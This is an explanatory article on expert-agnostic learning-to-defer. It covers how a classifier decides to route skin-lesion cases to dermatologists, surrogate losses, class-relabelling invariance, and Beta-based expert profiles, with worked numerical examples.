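# Expert-agnostic deferral: routing cases by an expert's measured performance without knowing who the expert is

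## How a model decides to hand a case to an expert

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides, for each case, whether to give its model's own answer or defer to an outside expert. Deferral means handing the case to the expert and using the expert's answer as the system's answer. An expert can be a person, such as a physician, or another model, usually a larger and more expensive one. In expert-agnostic deferral, the system judges an expert only by measured performance, with no information about who the expert is.

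Deferral grew out of classifiers that may abstain. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. In that older work, abstaining usually carries the same penalty on every case, so the skill of whoever takes the case has no effect. Madras and colleagues changed this in 2018 by making the penalty depend on the expert's own decisions. Most examples since then come from medicine, but Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also describe content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest.

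Under deferral, either the model or the expert answers each case, whereas a model could instead advise the expert. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people rely too heavily on a model's suggestion when it is wrong, and that a person advised by a model rarely outperforms both the person and the model working alone.

### A skin clinic with dermatologists on call

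Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort each photograph of a skin lesion into one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary mole, and has several dermatologists on call. The seven diagnoses match the classes in HAM10000, a public collection of 10,000 skin-lesion images that much of this research uses. HAM10000 contains no answers from individual dermatologists (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025, *No Need for Learning to Defer?*), so researchers who test deferral on it have to simulate the experts.

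The clinic's system has two parts. The *classifier* $h$ takes a photograph $x$ and returns a diagnosis. The *rejector* $r$ takes the same photograph and returns 0 (keep the case) or 1 (defer it). If the rejector defers the case, a dermatologist makes her own diagnosis $m$.

The true diagnosis $y$ is separate from $m$, even when $y$ also came from people. In a chest X-ray example from Mozannar and colleagues, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and $m$ the reading of one radiologist who had no part in that consensus. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks. For example, a dermatologist can ask how fast the lesion grew, and so can beat even the best possible classifier based on the photograph alone.

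### The system loss and the optimal rule

The natural way to score the whole system is to count its wrong final answers, whoever gave them. Mozannar and Sontag write this as the 0-1 system loss:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Only the classifier's mistakes count on cases the model keeps, and only the expert's mistakes count on cases it defers.

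The best possible rule follows by looking at one photograph at a time. If the system keeps the case and answers with class $k$, it errs with probability $1-P(y=k\mid x)$, so it should pick the most probable class. If it defers, it errs with probability $1-P(m=y\mid x)$. The smaller error wins, so the system should defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

In words: defer when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least the model's highest class probability. (At an exact tie either choice gives the same expected error.)

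For one photograph from the clinic, the class probabilities are 0.48 for melanoma, 0.40 for ordinary mole and 0.12 for the other five diagnoses together. Dermatologist A is right on 70 percent of photographs like this one, and dermatologist B on 45 percent. If the system answers "melanoma" itself, its probability of error is 0.52. That probability is 0.30 if it defers to A and 0.55 if it defers to B, so it should defer to A. Over a hundred such photographs, deferring to A instead of answering "melanoma" prevents about 22 wrong diagnoses.

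A low class probability doesn't justify deferral by itself. If only B were on duty, the system should keep this case, even though its own answer is uncertain. The expert's probability also concerns this particular photograph, so B might have the better average over the whole clinic and still be the wrong person to ask about a lesion that could be either a melanoma or a mole.

Consulting an expert can also carry a penalty, separate from the expert's mistakes. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) adds a fixed penalty $c_0$ to the expert's expected error, on a scale where one mistake counts as 1. If $c_0$ is 0.25, the total for deferring to A is $0.30+0.25=0.55$, more than the 0.52 for keeping the case, so the system should answer by itself.

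### Why nobody trains on this loss directly

The clinic must estimate the rule's two probabilities from data. An obvious way is to train a classifier as usual, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two outputs. This works with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Training the classifier separately from the rejector can work badly when the model is limited. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but no straight line separates its classes. A straight line can separate the classes in the smaller group. A linear classifier trained alone tries to fit all the patients and is likely to fail on both groups. If it ignored the larger group, which the expert can handle, it could fit the smaller one well. This is the argument for training the classifier and rejector together, on a loss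 that measures the combined performance of the classifier and the expert.

The 0-1 system loss is poorly suited to training. Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss changes only when a decision changes, and a small adjustment usually changes none, so the network usually has no direction to follow. Training is also difficult because the best classifier and the best rejector depend on each other, since a mistake by the classifier counts only where the rejector keeps the case.

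Mozannar and colleagues proved that flat slopes are not the only difficulty. They took the simplest setting, with two classes and with a classifier and a rejector that each divide the cases along a straight boundary, and assumed that some such pair makes no mistakes. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a pair with error slightly below one half unless NP = RP, which would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm. By contrast, an ordinary linear classifier is easy to find when a perfect one exists.

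In the proof, the human always answers 0. The system then outputs 1 only where the rejector keeps the case *and* the classifier answers 1, which is the overlap of two half-spaces. Learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't rule out success on ordinary data, and the same paper gives an exact method that works on problems of moderate size. Training a neural network on photographs, however, requires a substitute for the 0-1 loss.

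### The softmax surrogate and its "defer" output

That something is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that training can follow downhill and whose lowest point gives the same decisions as the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag found the first one for deferral with more than two classes. They treat deferral as one more class. The clinic's network gets eight outputs instead of seven: a score $g_k(x)$ for each diagnosis $k$ and a score $g_\perp(x)$ for "defer". The softmax function turns the eight scores into positive shares that sum to one, $p_i(x)=e^{g_i(x)}/\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}$. The loss on one training case is

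$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term, the standard loss for training classifiers, rewards a large share for the true diagnosis. The second term rewards a large share for "defer" when the expert answered the case correctly, and the two terms then compete because the shares sum to one. When the expert was wrong, the second term is zero, so training pushes the network only toward the true diagnosis. At run time the system defers when $g_\perp(x)$ is at least as high as the highest class score.

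It isn't obvious that this tug-of-war should settle at the optimal rule. To see that it does, average the loss over many cases with the same $x$:

$$-\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\,\log p_k(x)\;-\;P(m=y\mid x)\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The class weights sum to 1 and the "defer" weight adds $P(m=y\mid x)$, so at the minimum

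$$p_k(x)=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)},\qquad p_\perp(x)=\frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}.$$

Every value shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. For the photograph above, with A as the only expert, the factor is $1/1.70$. Melanoma gets a share of 0.28, mole 0.24, the other five diagnoses 0.07 together, and "defer" 0.41, which is the largest, as it should be.

Statisticians call a surrogate with this property *consistent*. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of functions, so results can be worse in practice. Mozannar and colleagues built a synthetic problem that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can solve without error, but the surrogate losses that existed at the time all failed to find a good pair. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the softmax surrogate fits its training data poorly when there is a fixed penalty for consulting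 the expert. Still, the softmax surrogate needs only one extra output and a changed loss function, and most later designs start from it.

### One output for each expert

The clinic has several dermatologists, so the rejector must also choose whom to ask. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the surrogate in the most direct way. Their rejector returns 0 to keep the case or a number $j$ to send it to expert $j$. The optimal rule barely changes: find the expert with the highest chance of being right on this case, and defer to that expert if the chance beats the model's top class probability. The network now has a separate "defer" score for every expert, and the loss has a separate reward for each:

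$$L=-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{\perp,j}(x).$$

With $K$ classes and $J$ experts, the network has $K+J$ outputs. Mao and colleagues generalise the loss to other costs and base losses, but their label set also grows by one label for each pre-defined expert.

The standard form of this training needs every expert's answer on every training case. In the HAM10000 experiments of Bary and colleagues, the conventional methods used nine simulated experts, each of whom labelled 8,000 images. A real clinic with nine experts would have to collect 72,000 diagnoses before using the system on patients.

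In the softmax version, the outputs also depend on one another. When A and B are both on call, the divisor for the example photograph becomes $1+0.70+0.45=2.15$. A's share is 0.33, melanoma's 0.22 and B's 0.21. The order is still correct, but A's share has dropped from 0.41 although A's skill is unchanged. Estimation errors can spread in the same way. Using a standard set of small photographs, Verma and colleagues simulated four experts, one of whom always guessed at random. As they made the other three more accurate, the system's estimate of the guesser's reliability got worse, almost in step. A variant of the loss that gives each expert an independent yes-or-no estimate didn't have this problem.

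*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) keeps a softmax for the diagnoses and gives every expert an independent output, so one expert's success no longer disturbs the scores of the others. This improves how the network learns about its experts, but output $j$ still stands for expert $j$.

This ties the system to a fixed list of people. What the network learned about dermatologist A in training is stored in the weights behind A's output. At run time the network receives only a photograph, so it cannot detect that someone new has replaced A. Suppose C takes over A's shift and is right on only 40 percent of photographs like the one above. The system still sends C the case, and the chance of error is 0.60, compared with 0.52 if the model had decided alone. The scores do not show that deferral has made an error more likely.

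This situation is common in hospitals. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a radiologist filling in from a neighbouring hospital, a new member of staff, and a radiologist from the training data whose abilities have since declined through illness. The last example is the most telling because the system misjudges the radiologist's ability even though the name on the roster is correct.

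*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) relaxes part of this by letting experts come and go between cases. The system receives a list of available experts, ignores the scores of all others, and keeps learning from whether the expert it consulted was right. It can therefore handle experts who work in shifts and gradual changes in their skill. But its table of weights has one row for each class and one for each expert in the pool, so a dermatologist from outside the pool has no row. All of these designs need a new output and some form of retraining to add a new expert.

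An expert who contributed nothing to the training data is an *unseen expert*. A clinic can fairly easily collect a *context set* for such an expert, which is a small set of cases with known answers, along with the expert's own answers. C, for example, might diagnose a few dozen old photographs on the first morning. Tailor and colleagues gave the rejector a second input describing the current expert, which can be a learned summary of the context set. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) and its follow-up, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026), instead give the rejector explicit performance statistics computed from the context set.

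The optimal rule depends on the expert only through the probability that they are right about the case at hand, so a model may not need to know who the expert is. In the one-output-per-expert design, the model uses an expert's position on the list only to look up that probability. A context set provides evidence about the same probability, though an expert's performance on a few dozen old photographs is weak evidence of how they will do on a new one. The question is whether a rejector can use this record instead of the expert's identity and still send the right cases to the right people.

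## What it means for a deferral rule not to know who the expert is

Researchers use "expert-agnostic" for at least three properties of a deferral rule. The term could also suggest that the rule ignores how good the expert is, a fourth property that nobody wants. Proving that a rule has one of these properties doesn't prove that it has the others.

### Four things "expert-agnostic" can mean

A rule is *name-blind* if it scores every expert with the same function. Write the score for deferring case $x$ to expert $E$ as

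$$g_\perp(x,E)=f\big(x,\,s(E)\big),$$

where $s(E)$ is the record of the expert's performance and $f$ is the same for everyone. Two experts with the same record then get the same score on the same photograph. The networks of Verma and colleagues and Mao and colleagues fail this test because two dermatologists with identical records still have separate outputs. L2D-Pop, the method of Tailor and colleagues, passes it, since one "defer" output serves every expert. Since all experts train the same function, the training data can be patchy: the number of experts who answered can vary from case to case, and two cases need not have any expert in common.

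Even when the rejector applies the same function to every expert, its second input, the expert's description, can reveal who the expert is. The simplest description Tailor and colleagues consider is a table of facts, such as years in practice, certificates and the quality of past diagnoses. On a small staff, years in practice alone might identify one person. The versions of L2D-Pop they then develop use the context set instead, so only the expert's answers matter.

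A rule is *class-blind* if its decisions stay the same when someone renames the diagnoses everywhere at once. Such a rule can use the fact that an expert is strong in the class the model favours, but not the fact that this class is melanoma. A rule that is both name-blind and class-blind is *identity-free*. L2D-Pop is name-blind but generally not class-blind. EA-L2D, the method of Strong and colleagues, and IFD, the method of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, are meant to be identity-free.

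Bary and colleagues call their method "model- and expert-agnostic" because it works with any expert and has no rejector to train. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a list of plausible classes that includes the true class with a chosen probability. When several classes remain on the list, the method picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. The method is training-free, but it still needs a small set of assessed answers from each expert. Bary and colleagues leave experts with no assessed answers to future work.

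L2D-Pop, EA-L2D and IFD train a rejector only once, on a sample of experts, and can then take on a new expert without further training. The exception is one version of L2D-Pop, which fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on each new expert's context set and so needs a few more training steps each time.

Finally, a rule could ignore the individual expert's competence. Nobody proposes this as a solution, but Tailor and colleagues use something close to it as a baseline. It estimates how often the *average* member of the population would be right on a case and gives every expert that score, whoever they are. Suppose half the population resembles dermatologist A from the earlier example (right on 70 percent of such photographs) and half resembles C (40 percent). The average is 55 percent, which beats the model's 48 percent, so the baseline defers even when C is on duty, although C is less accurate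 than the model and should not get the case.

| Method | Same score for the same record | Unchanged when all classes are renamed | Accepts a new expert without more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per expert, as in Verma and colleagues | No | Uses no record | No |
| Average-expert baseline of Tailor and colleagues | Yes, ignores the record | Uses no record | Yes |
| L2D-Pop with a context encoder | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
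| EA-L2D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IFD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conformal method of Bary and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if it treats all classes alike | Yes, and has no rejector to train |

### Renaming every class at once

Let $\pi$ be a permutation of the $K$ classes, which means a one-to-one reassignment of their names. A *coherent relabelling* applies the same $\pi$ to the true class, the model's probabilities, the expert's answers and the expert's profile:

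$$y'=\pi(y),\qquad P'(\pi(k)\mid x)=P(k\mid x),\qquad m'=\pi(m),\qquad \mu'_{\pi(k)}=\mu_k.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the expert's accuracy on cases whose true class is $k$, and the primes mark the relabelled versions. Relabelling doesn't change the photograph $x$. A class-blind rule makes the same decision before and after relabelling, for every $\pi$.

The optimal rule, which defers when $P(m=y\mid x,E)\geq\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$, has this property. Relabelling only reorders the $K$ probabilities on the right-hand side, so their maximum stays the same. Because $\pi$ is one-to-one, $\pi(m)=\pi(y)$ exactly when $m=y$, so relabelling doesn't change whether the expert is right, and the left-hand side stays the same too. This is Proposition 3.1 of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*.

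The same result follows from a sum that Mozannar and Sontag use in their consistency proof, and the sum also shows what a profile contributes:

$$P(m=y\mid x)=\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\;P(m=k\mid y=k,x).$$

Each term multiplies the probability of a class by the expert's chance of recognising that class. Coherent relabelling reorders the terms, but each class probability is still multiplied by the same chance of recognition.

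To see this with numbers, put the clinic's five less likely diagnoses into one class, "other". The photograph then has probabilities of 0.48 for melanoma, 0.40 for ordinary mole and 0.12 for other. Dermatologist D is a melanoma specialist who recognises 90 percent of melanomas but only 35 percent of moles and 35 percent of the rest. Suppose that D is equally likely to be right on every photograph of the same class, so that these rates apply to this photograph too. D's chance of being right is

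$$0.48\times0.90+0.40\times0.35+0.12\times0.35=0.614,$$

which is more than 0.48, so the system should defer. Now suppose that a software update stores the three classes in reverse order. The model's probabilities become 0.12, 0.40 and 0.48, and D's accuracies become 0.35, 0.35 and 0.90. The sum is still 0.614, and D should still get the case.

### Moving only the expert's strengths

An *expert-only relabelling* permutes the expert's profile and leaves the true classes and the model's probabilities alone. The result describes a different expert, someone with the same set of accuracies attached to different diagnoses. (It doesn't describe a clerical error in which the clinic files an expert's answers under the wrong codes. In that case correct answers would count as mistakes, and the profile would be wrong.)

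Dermatologist F, for example, recognises 90 percent of the "other" class and 35 percent of melanomas and moles. F's chance of being right on the same photograph is 0.416, so the system should keep the case. Dermatologist G, who recognises 90 percent of moles, has a 0.57 chance, so the system should defer to G. In the table below, each pair gives the model's probability for a class and then the expert's accuracy on it.

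| Expert and order of classes | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Expert's chance | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, original order | 0.48, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.614 | Defer |
| D, everything reversed | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.90 | 0.614 | Defer |
| F, original order | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.90 | 0.416 | Keep |
| G, original order | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.570 | Defer |

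An expert-only relabelling does not always flip the decision, as G shows, but it generally changes the expert's chance of being right, and a good rule has to respond to that change. This rules out some easy ways to make a rule class-blind, such as averaging each profile over the classes. D, F and G would then all score 0.533, and the system would defer to F by mistake. A useful class-blind rule has to ignore class names but still track whether the expert is strong on the classes to which the model gives high probability.

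### What Proposition 3 of EA-L2D proves

Strong and colleagues state their version of the property as Proposition 3, with a proof in Appendix A.2 of the May 2025 revision. According to the proposition, the rejector's decision depends on performance statistics and not on who the expert is or what the specialty is called. The argument has three premises:

1. After training, the rejector is a fixed function, so the same inputs always give the same score.
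2. Everything the rejector receives about an expert is a performance statistic from the context set. The expert's name and the label of the specialty are not inputs.
3. Two experts have the same statistics, and the rejector's other inputs are the same as well.

Both experts therefore get the same score and the same decision, even if one specialises in melanomas and the other in moles. The proof uses only the fact that equal inputs to a function give equal outputs.

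The first premise holds for any ordinary network once training ends, and the third only specifies which pairs of experts the proposition covers. Only the second premise is substantive, and it is a fact about the design that a reader can check in the list of inputs. The proposition is therefore true but modest. It is also narrower than it may look, because it concerns *measured* statistics rather than skill. Two equally skilled dermatologists will usually make different mistakes on a few dozen photographs, so their statistics will differ and the proposition won't apply to them.

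The proposition also does not show that the decisions are good. A rule that never defers satisfies it, and so does a rule that defers only to experts with an accuracy below 20 percent, because both rules treat experts with the same statistics the same way.

A similar problem has occurred in simulated robot navigation. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a team of robots controlled by one network. A training penalty made the network less sensitive to the order in which it received the robots, but it could also lead the network to give every robot the same action. The order then makes no difference, but only because the network no longer distinguishes between the robots. The experiments were small, and a deferral rule is not a team of robots, but in both cases a test for invariance has to come with a test of performance.

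### Why a standard encoder is not class-blind

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* proves that the optimal rule is class-blind, so a designer who considers only class-blind rules doesn't exclude the best one. This result is stronger than Proposition 3 of EA-L2D, which doesn't address the optimal rule. Theorem 3.1 of *Identity-Free Deferral* shows that the encoder of L2D-Pop, which turns a context set into a description of the expert, is in general not class-blind.

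Tailor and colleagues correctly call their encoder permutation-invariant, meaning that the order of the examples in the context set makes no difference. If C diagnoses the same thirty photographs in a different order, the description of C stays the same. Renaming the classes is a different kind of permutation. Each diagnosis enters the network in a form that depends on its position in the list of classes, such as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for melanoma. The network learns separate weights for each position, so moving melanoma to another position usually changes the output.

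A toy rejector with one weight per class shows how this happens. Let its score for an expert be

$$s=w_1\mu_1+w_2\mu_2+w_3\mu_3.$$

Suppose that all the specialists in the training data were good at melanoma, and training settled on the weights 1, 0 and 0. D's score is then 0.90, but it falls to 0.35 after the software update that reverses the order of the classes, although D, the photograph and the information the model has are unchanged. The score stays the same under every relabelling of every profile only if the three weights are equal. But with equal weights, the score depends only on average accuracy, so the rejector can't distinguish D from F. Equal weights are also a special case that training has no particular tendency to produce, and "in general" in the theorem roughly means setting such cases aside.

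The optimal rule multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the expert's accuracy on the same class, then sums the products. This sum is class-blind and still separates D from F, so the two goals are compatible, but the network must be structured to pair each probability with the matching accuracy. Adding the probabilities as three more terms, each with its own weight, doesn't help because it doesn't pair them.

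Real clinics don't reorder their diagnoses between training and use, so the theorem matters in practice mainly because of new experts. Suppose F arrives at a clinic whose training data contained only melanoma specialists like D. On a photograph with probabilities of 0.48 for other, 0.40 for mole and 0.12 for melanoma, F has a 0.614 chance of being right, the same as D on the original photograph. The two situations differ only by a coherent relabelling, so a class-blind rule must treat them alike, and whatever it learned from D applies to F immediately. The toy rejector instead gives F a score of 0.35 because it learned to rely on strength in the melanoma position. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* calls this an identity shortcut, and its Corollary 3.1 links the lack of invariance to trouble with expert-only relabelling.

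With seven diagnoses, the model's top class and an expert's best class can be paired in 49 ways. A rule that depends on class positions may have to learn each pair separately. A class-blind rule can have less to learn because it only distinguishes whether the two classes match, as they do in 7 of the pairs, or differ, as in the other 42.

IFD gets its invariance from *roles*. A role is a class identified from the data, such as the model's top class or the class in which the expert has the highest estimated accuracy. The rejector receives six numbers computed at these two roles, including the model's confidence in its top class and the expert's estimated accuracy there. When someone reorders the classes coherently, each role's numbers move with it, so the rejector's inputs stay the same. This argument proves the paper's Proposition 4.2, and Corollary 4.1 extends the result to the "defer" score.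 The inputs do change when the expert's strengths move to different classes. D's best class is the model's top class, where D's accuracy is 0.90, while F's best class is a different one, and F's accuracy at the model's top class is 0.35. The invariance proof does not establish whether six numbers are enough for a good decision.

Theorem 3.1 shows that a relabelling can change the output of a standard encoder, but it doesn't establish by how much, or how often the change would flip a decision. An encoder trained on a wide enough variety of experts might become nearly class-blind without any special design. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* suggests that training with randomly permuted labels could help a network become class-blind, as could using encoders whose internal values move along with the classes. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect trouble from L2D-Pop when the experts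 are unlike those in training, but only experiments can show how much.

The result about the optimal rule is also limited because it assumes true probabilities. A real rejector gets the model's estimates, which may be less accurate for some classes than for others. If the clinic's model is systematically overconfident about melanoma but not about moles, a reported 0.48 for melanoma corresponds to a lower true probability than a reported 0.48 for mole. Unlike a class-blind rejector, one that is given the class of each probability could learn to correct for this.

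### Cases that test the definition

An identity-free rule may still have detailed information about an expert. D's full profile, which lists each accuracy next to its class name, shows that D is a melanoma specialist. IFD removes the class names before the rejector receives the profile, so the profile no longer shows that the specialty is melanoma. It still contains the information the rejector needs: that D has a specialty, how strong it is, and whether it matches the model's top class for this photograph.

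A name-blind rule treats experts with equal records the same way, but a record can still identify someone. If D is the only dermatologist at the clinic with an accuracy above 85 percent in any class, a rule that defers only to experts above that threshold will in practice always choose D. The rule is still name-blind, because anyone else with D's record would get the same cases.

The photograph also contains information about the class. Coherent relabelling does not change $x$, so the rule "defer every photograph with an irregular dark border" passes the formal test, even if nearly all such photographs are melanomas. The test only detects rules that rely on the *labels*. L2D-Pop's rejector takes the photograph as an input and could learn to recognise melanomas from their appearance, whatever their code in the database. IFD is stricter than the formal definition requires, because its "defer"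 score depends on the photograph only through the model's probabilities at the two roles.

Small details of the software can make a decision depend on the names again. With a short context set, an expert may have the same estimated accuracy in two classes, and the program must choose one as the expert's best. If it takes whichever comes first in the list, reordering the list can change the choice and perhaps the decision. The proof that roles move with their classes requires either a unique best class or a way of breaking ties that doesn't use the order. IFD also lets the designer enter a different initial guess about the expert's accuracy for each class, and these guesses must move with their classes when the list is reordered. Otherwise, the profile changes and the invariance is lost.

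Real differences between hospitals' lists of diagnoses are also more complicated than a permutation. One hospital may split "ordinary mole" into two diagnoses, or merge two that another keeps separate. No one-to-one renaming turns one list into the other, so the theorems don't apply. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* claims invariance only for coherent relabelling and leaves partial changes like these open.

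### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same, but missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a mole for one. Verma and colleagues derive the optimal rule for general losses, where the loss from a wrong answer can depend on both the answer and the true class. The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, whether that is one of its own possible answers or deferring to one of the experts. Whether this rule is class-blind depends on the losses.

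Suppose that missing a melanoma counts as three ordinary mistakes. On the original photograph, the model's best answer is "melanoma". It is wrong with probability 0.52, and none of these mistakes is a missed melanoma, so the expected cost is 0.52. D misses 10 percent of melanomas and 65 percent of everything else, for an expected cost of

$$3\times0.48\times0.10+0.40\times0.65+0.12\times0.65=0.482.$$

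The system should defer to D, though by a smaller margin than before.

Now take a second photograph, with 0.48 for mole, 0.40 for melanoma and 0.12 for other, and let G, the mole specialist, be on duty. Apart from the names of the classes, this is the same situation as D with the first photograph. The costs make it different. If the system keeps the case, its best answer is now "melanoma" even though a mole is more likely, and the expected cost is 0.60. Deferring to G costs

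$$0.48\times0.10+3\times0.40\times0.65+0.12\times0.65=0.906,$$

mostly because G misses so many melanomas. The system should keep this case.

A rule that depends only on the model's probabilities and the expert's accuracies, without names, receives the same numbers for both photographs. It must therefore make the same decision for both, and one of those decisions will be wrong. More training data can't fix this, because the inputs don't include the information that distinguishes the photographs.

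Let $\ell(a,b)$ be the cost of answering $a$ when the truth is $b$. Equal costs avoid the problem because they contain no information about particular classes, and renaming the classes leaves the 0-1 loss exactly as it was. A table of costs with a special entry for melanoma does change unless its entries move along with the classes:

$$\ell'(\pi(a),\pi(b))=\ell(a,b).$$

This can be fixed by making the costs inputs to the rule and keeping each cost attached to its class when the classes are relabelled. The optimal rule is then again unchanged by coherent relabelling. In a design based on roles, the rejector could receive the cost of missing a case of the model's top class, which is 3 for the first photograph and 1 for the second. It could then distinguish the two photographs without receiving the word "melanoma". None of IFD's six inputs is a cost, so a clinic that cares more about melanomas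 would have to add one or handle melanomas with a separate rule that uses the name.

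## A deferral rule that reads six numbers

EA-L2D and its successor IFD follow almost the same procedure. They turn each expert's context set into a profile once, in advance. For each new case, they take four numbers from the profile and two from the model's probabilities, and a small neural network converts these six numbers into a "defer" score for that expert. The system then compares this score with the model's highest class score. Every step before the network is arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

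### Turning a context set into a profile

Suppose dermatologist D, the melanoma specialist, spends the first morning at the clinic classifying 45 old photographs: 15 melanomas, 15 moles and 15 from the class "other". D is right on 14 of the melanomas, 6 of the moles and 5 of the others. The system keeps only these counts, not whether D mistook the missed melanoma for a mole or for something else, because the profile only has to estimate how often D is right.

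Strong and colleagues treat D's accuracy on melanomas as an unknown number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and calculate how plausible each value is, given the counts. The simplest estimate would be the raw fraction, 14/15 or 93 percent, but raw fractions are misleading when the record is short. Someone who has diagnosed a single melanoma correctly would have an estimated accuracy of 100 percent.

Before the expert has answered anything, suppose that every value of $\theta$ is equally plausible, so that a graph of plausibility is a flat line. An expert with accuracy $\theta$ gives a right answer with probability $\theta$, so each right answer multiplies the height of the graph at $\theta$ by $\theta$. Each wrong answer multiplies it by $1-\theta$. After $t$ right answers out of $n$, the height is proportional to

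$$\theta^{\,t}\,(1-\theta)^{\,n-t}.$$

Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution, in this case $\mathrm{Beta}(t+1,\;n-t+1)$. Its mean and variance have simple formulas:

$$\mu=\frac{t+1}{n+2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(t+1)(n-t+1)}{(n+2)^2(n+3)}.$$

The mean is what the raw fraction would be if the expert had given one more right answer and one more wrong one. For D's melanomas the mean is 15/17, or 0.88, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.076. For D's moles the mean is 7/17, or 0.41, and the standard deviation is 0.116. For the "other" class the mean is 0.35. These means are fairly close to D's true accuracies of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35.

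The flat line is only one possible starting point, or *prior*. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* defines the prior more generally as $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_y,\beta_y)$ for each class $y$. This works as if the expert had already given $\alpha_y$ right and $\beta_y$ wrong answers. The flat prior sets both numbers to 1.

With seven diagnoses, a full profile has seven means and seven variances. The class with the highest mean is the expert's *estimated best class*, which for D is melanoma. The profile stays the same for every photograph until the clinic collects more answers from D. One version of Tailor and colleagues' encoder, however, searches for old cases similar to the new one. The Beta calculation cannot do that, but it has no weights to train, so it works the same way for an expert unlike anyone in the training data.

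### The six numbers

When a new photograph $x$ arrives, the classifier gives each class $k$ a probability $\rho_k(x)$. Two roles then determine what the rejector receives: the model's top class ("top") and the expert's estimated best class ("best"). The rejector's input is

$$z(x,E)=\big(\rho_{\text{top}},\;\rho_{\text{best}},\;\mu_{\text{top}},\;\sigma^2_{\text{top}},\;\mu_{\text{best}},\;\sigma^2_{\text{best}}\big).$$

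The first two numbers are the model's probabilities for the two classes. The other four are the expert's estimated accuracy and its variance, first for the model's top class and then for the expert's best class.

This example uses the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 0.48 for melanoma, 0.40 for mole and 0.12 for other. G, the mole specialist, and F, the specialist in the "other" class, also diagnose 45 old photographs, 15 from each class. Each correctly diagnoses 14 of the 15 in their specialty, 6 of the 15 melanomas and 5 of the 15 in the remaining class.

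| Input to the rejector | D (melanoma) | G (mole) | F (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for its top class | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Model's probability for the expert's best class | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Expert's mean accuracy at the model's top class | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Variance of that accuracy | 0.0058 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 |
| Expert's mean accuracy at the expert's best class | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
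| Variance of that accuracy | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |

For D, the same class fills both roles, so the six numbers contain only three different values. G and F differ only in the second row. The clinic should defer to G on this photograph but not to F, so the choice between them depends only on the model's probability for the expert's best class.

The number of inputs doesn't grow with the number of diagnoses. A clinic with a hundred diagnoses would have profiles of 200 numbers, and the rejector would still receive six. This keeps the network small but discards information. For example, dermatologist H might match F in the "other" class (14 of 15 right) and on melanomas (6 of 15), but be right on 13 of 15 moles while F is right on only 5. With these estimated accuracies, F has a 0.44 chance of being right on this photograph and H has a 0.63 chance. The best decision is to keep the case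 if F is on duty and to defer it if H is. But the rejector must give both the same score, because mole is neither the model's top class nor either expert's best class, and so H's six numbers are the same as F's.

This limit comes from these six numbers, not from class-blind rules in general. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* also allows inputs that summarise all the classes regardless of their order, such as the entropy of the model's probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) or the gaps between them after sorting. The expert's overall chance of being right, which separates F from H, is also class-blind, so a designer could add it as a seventh number.

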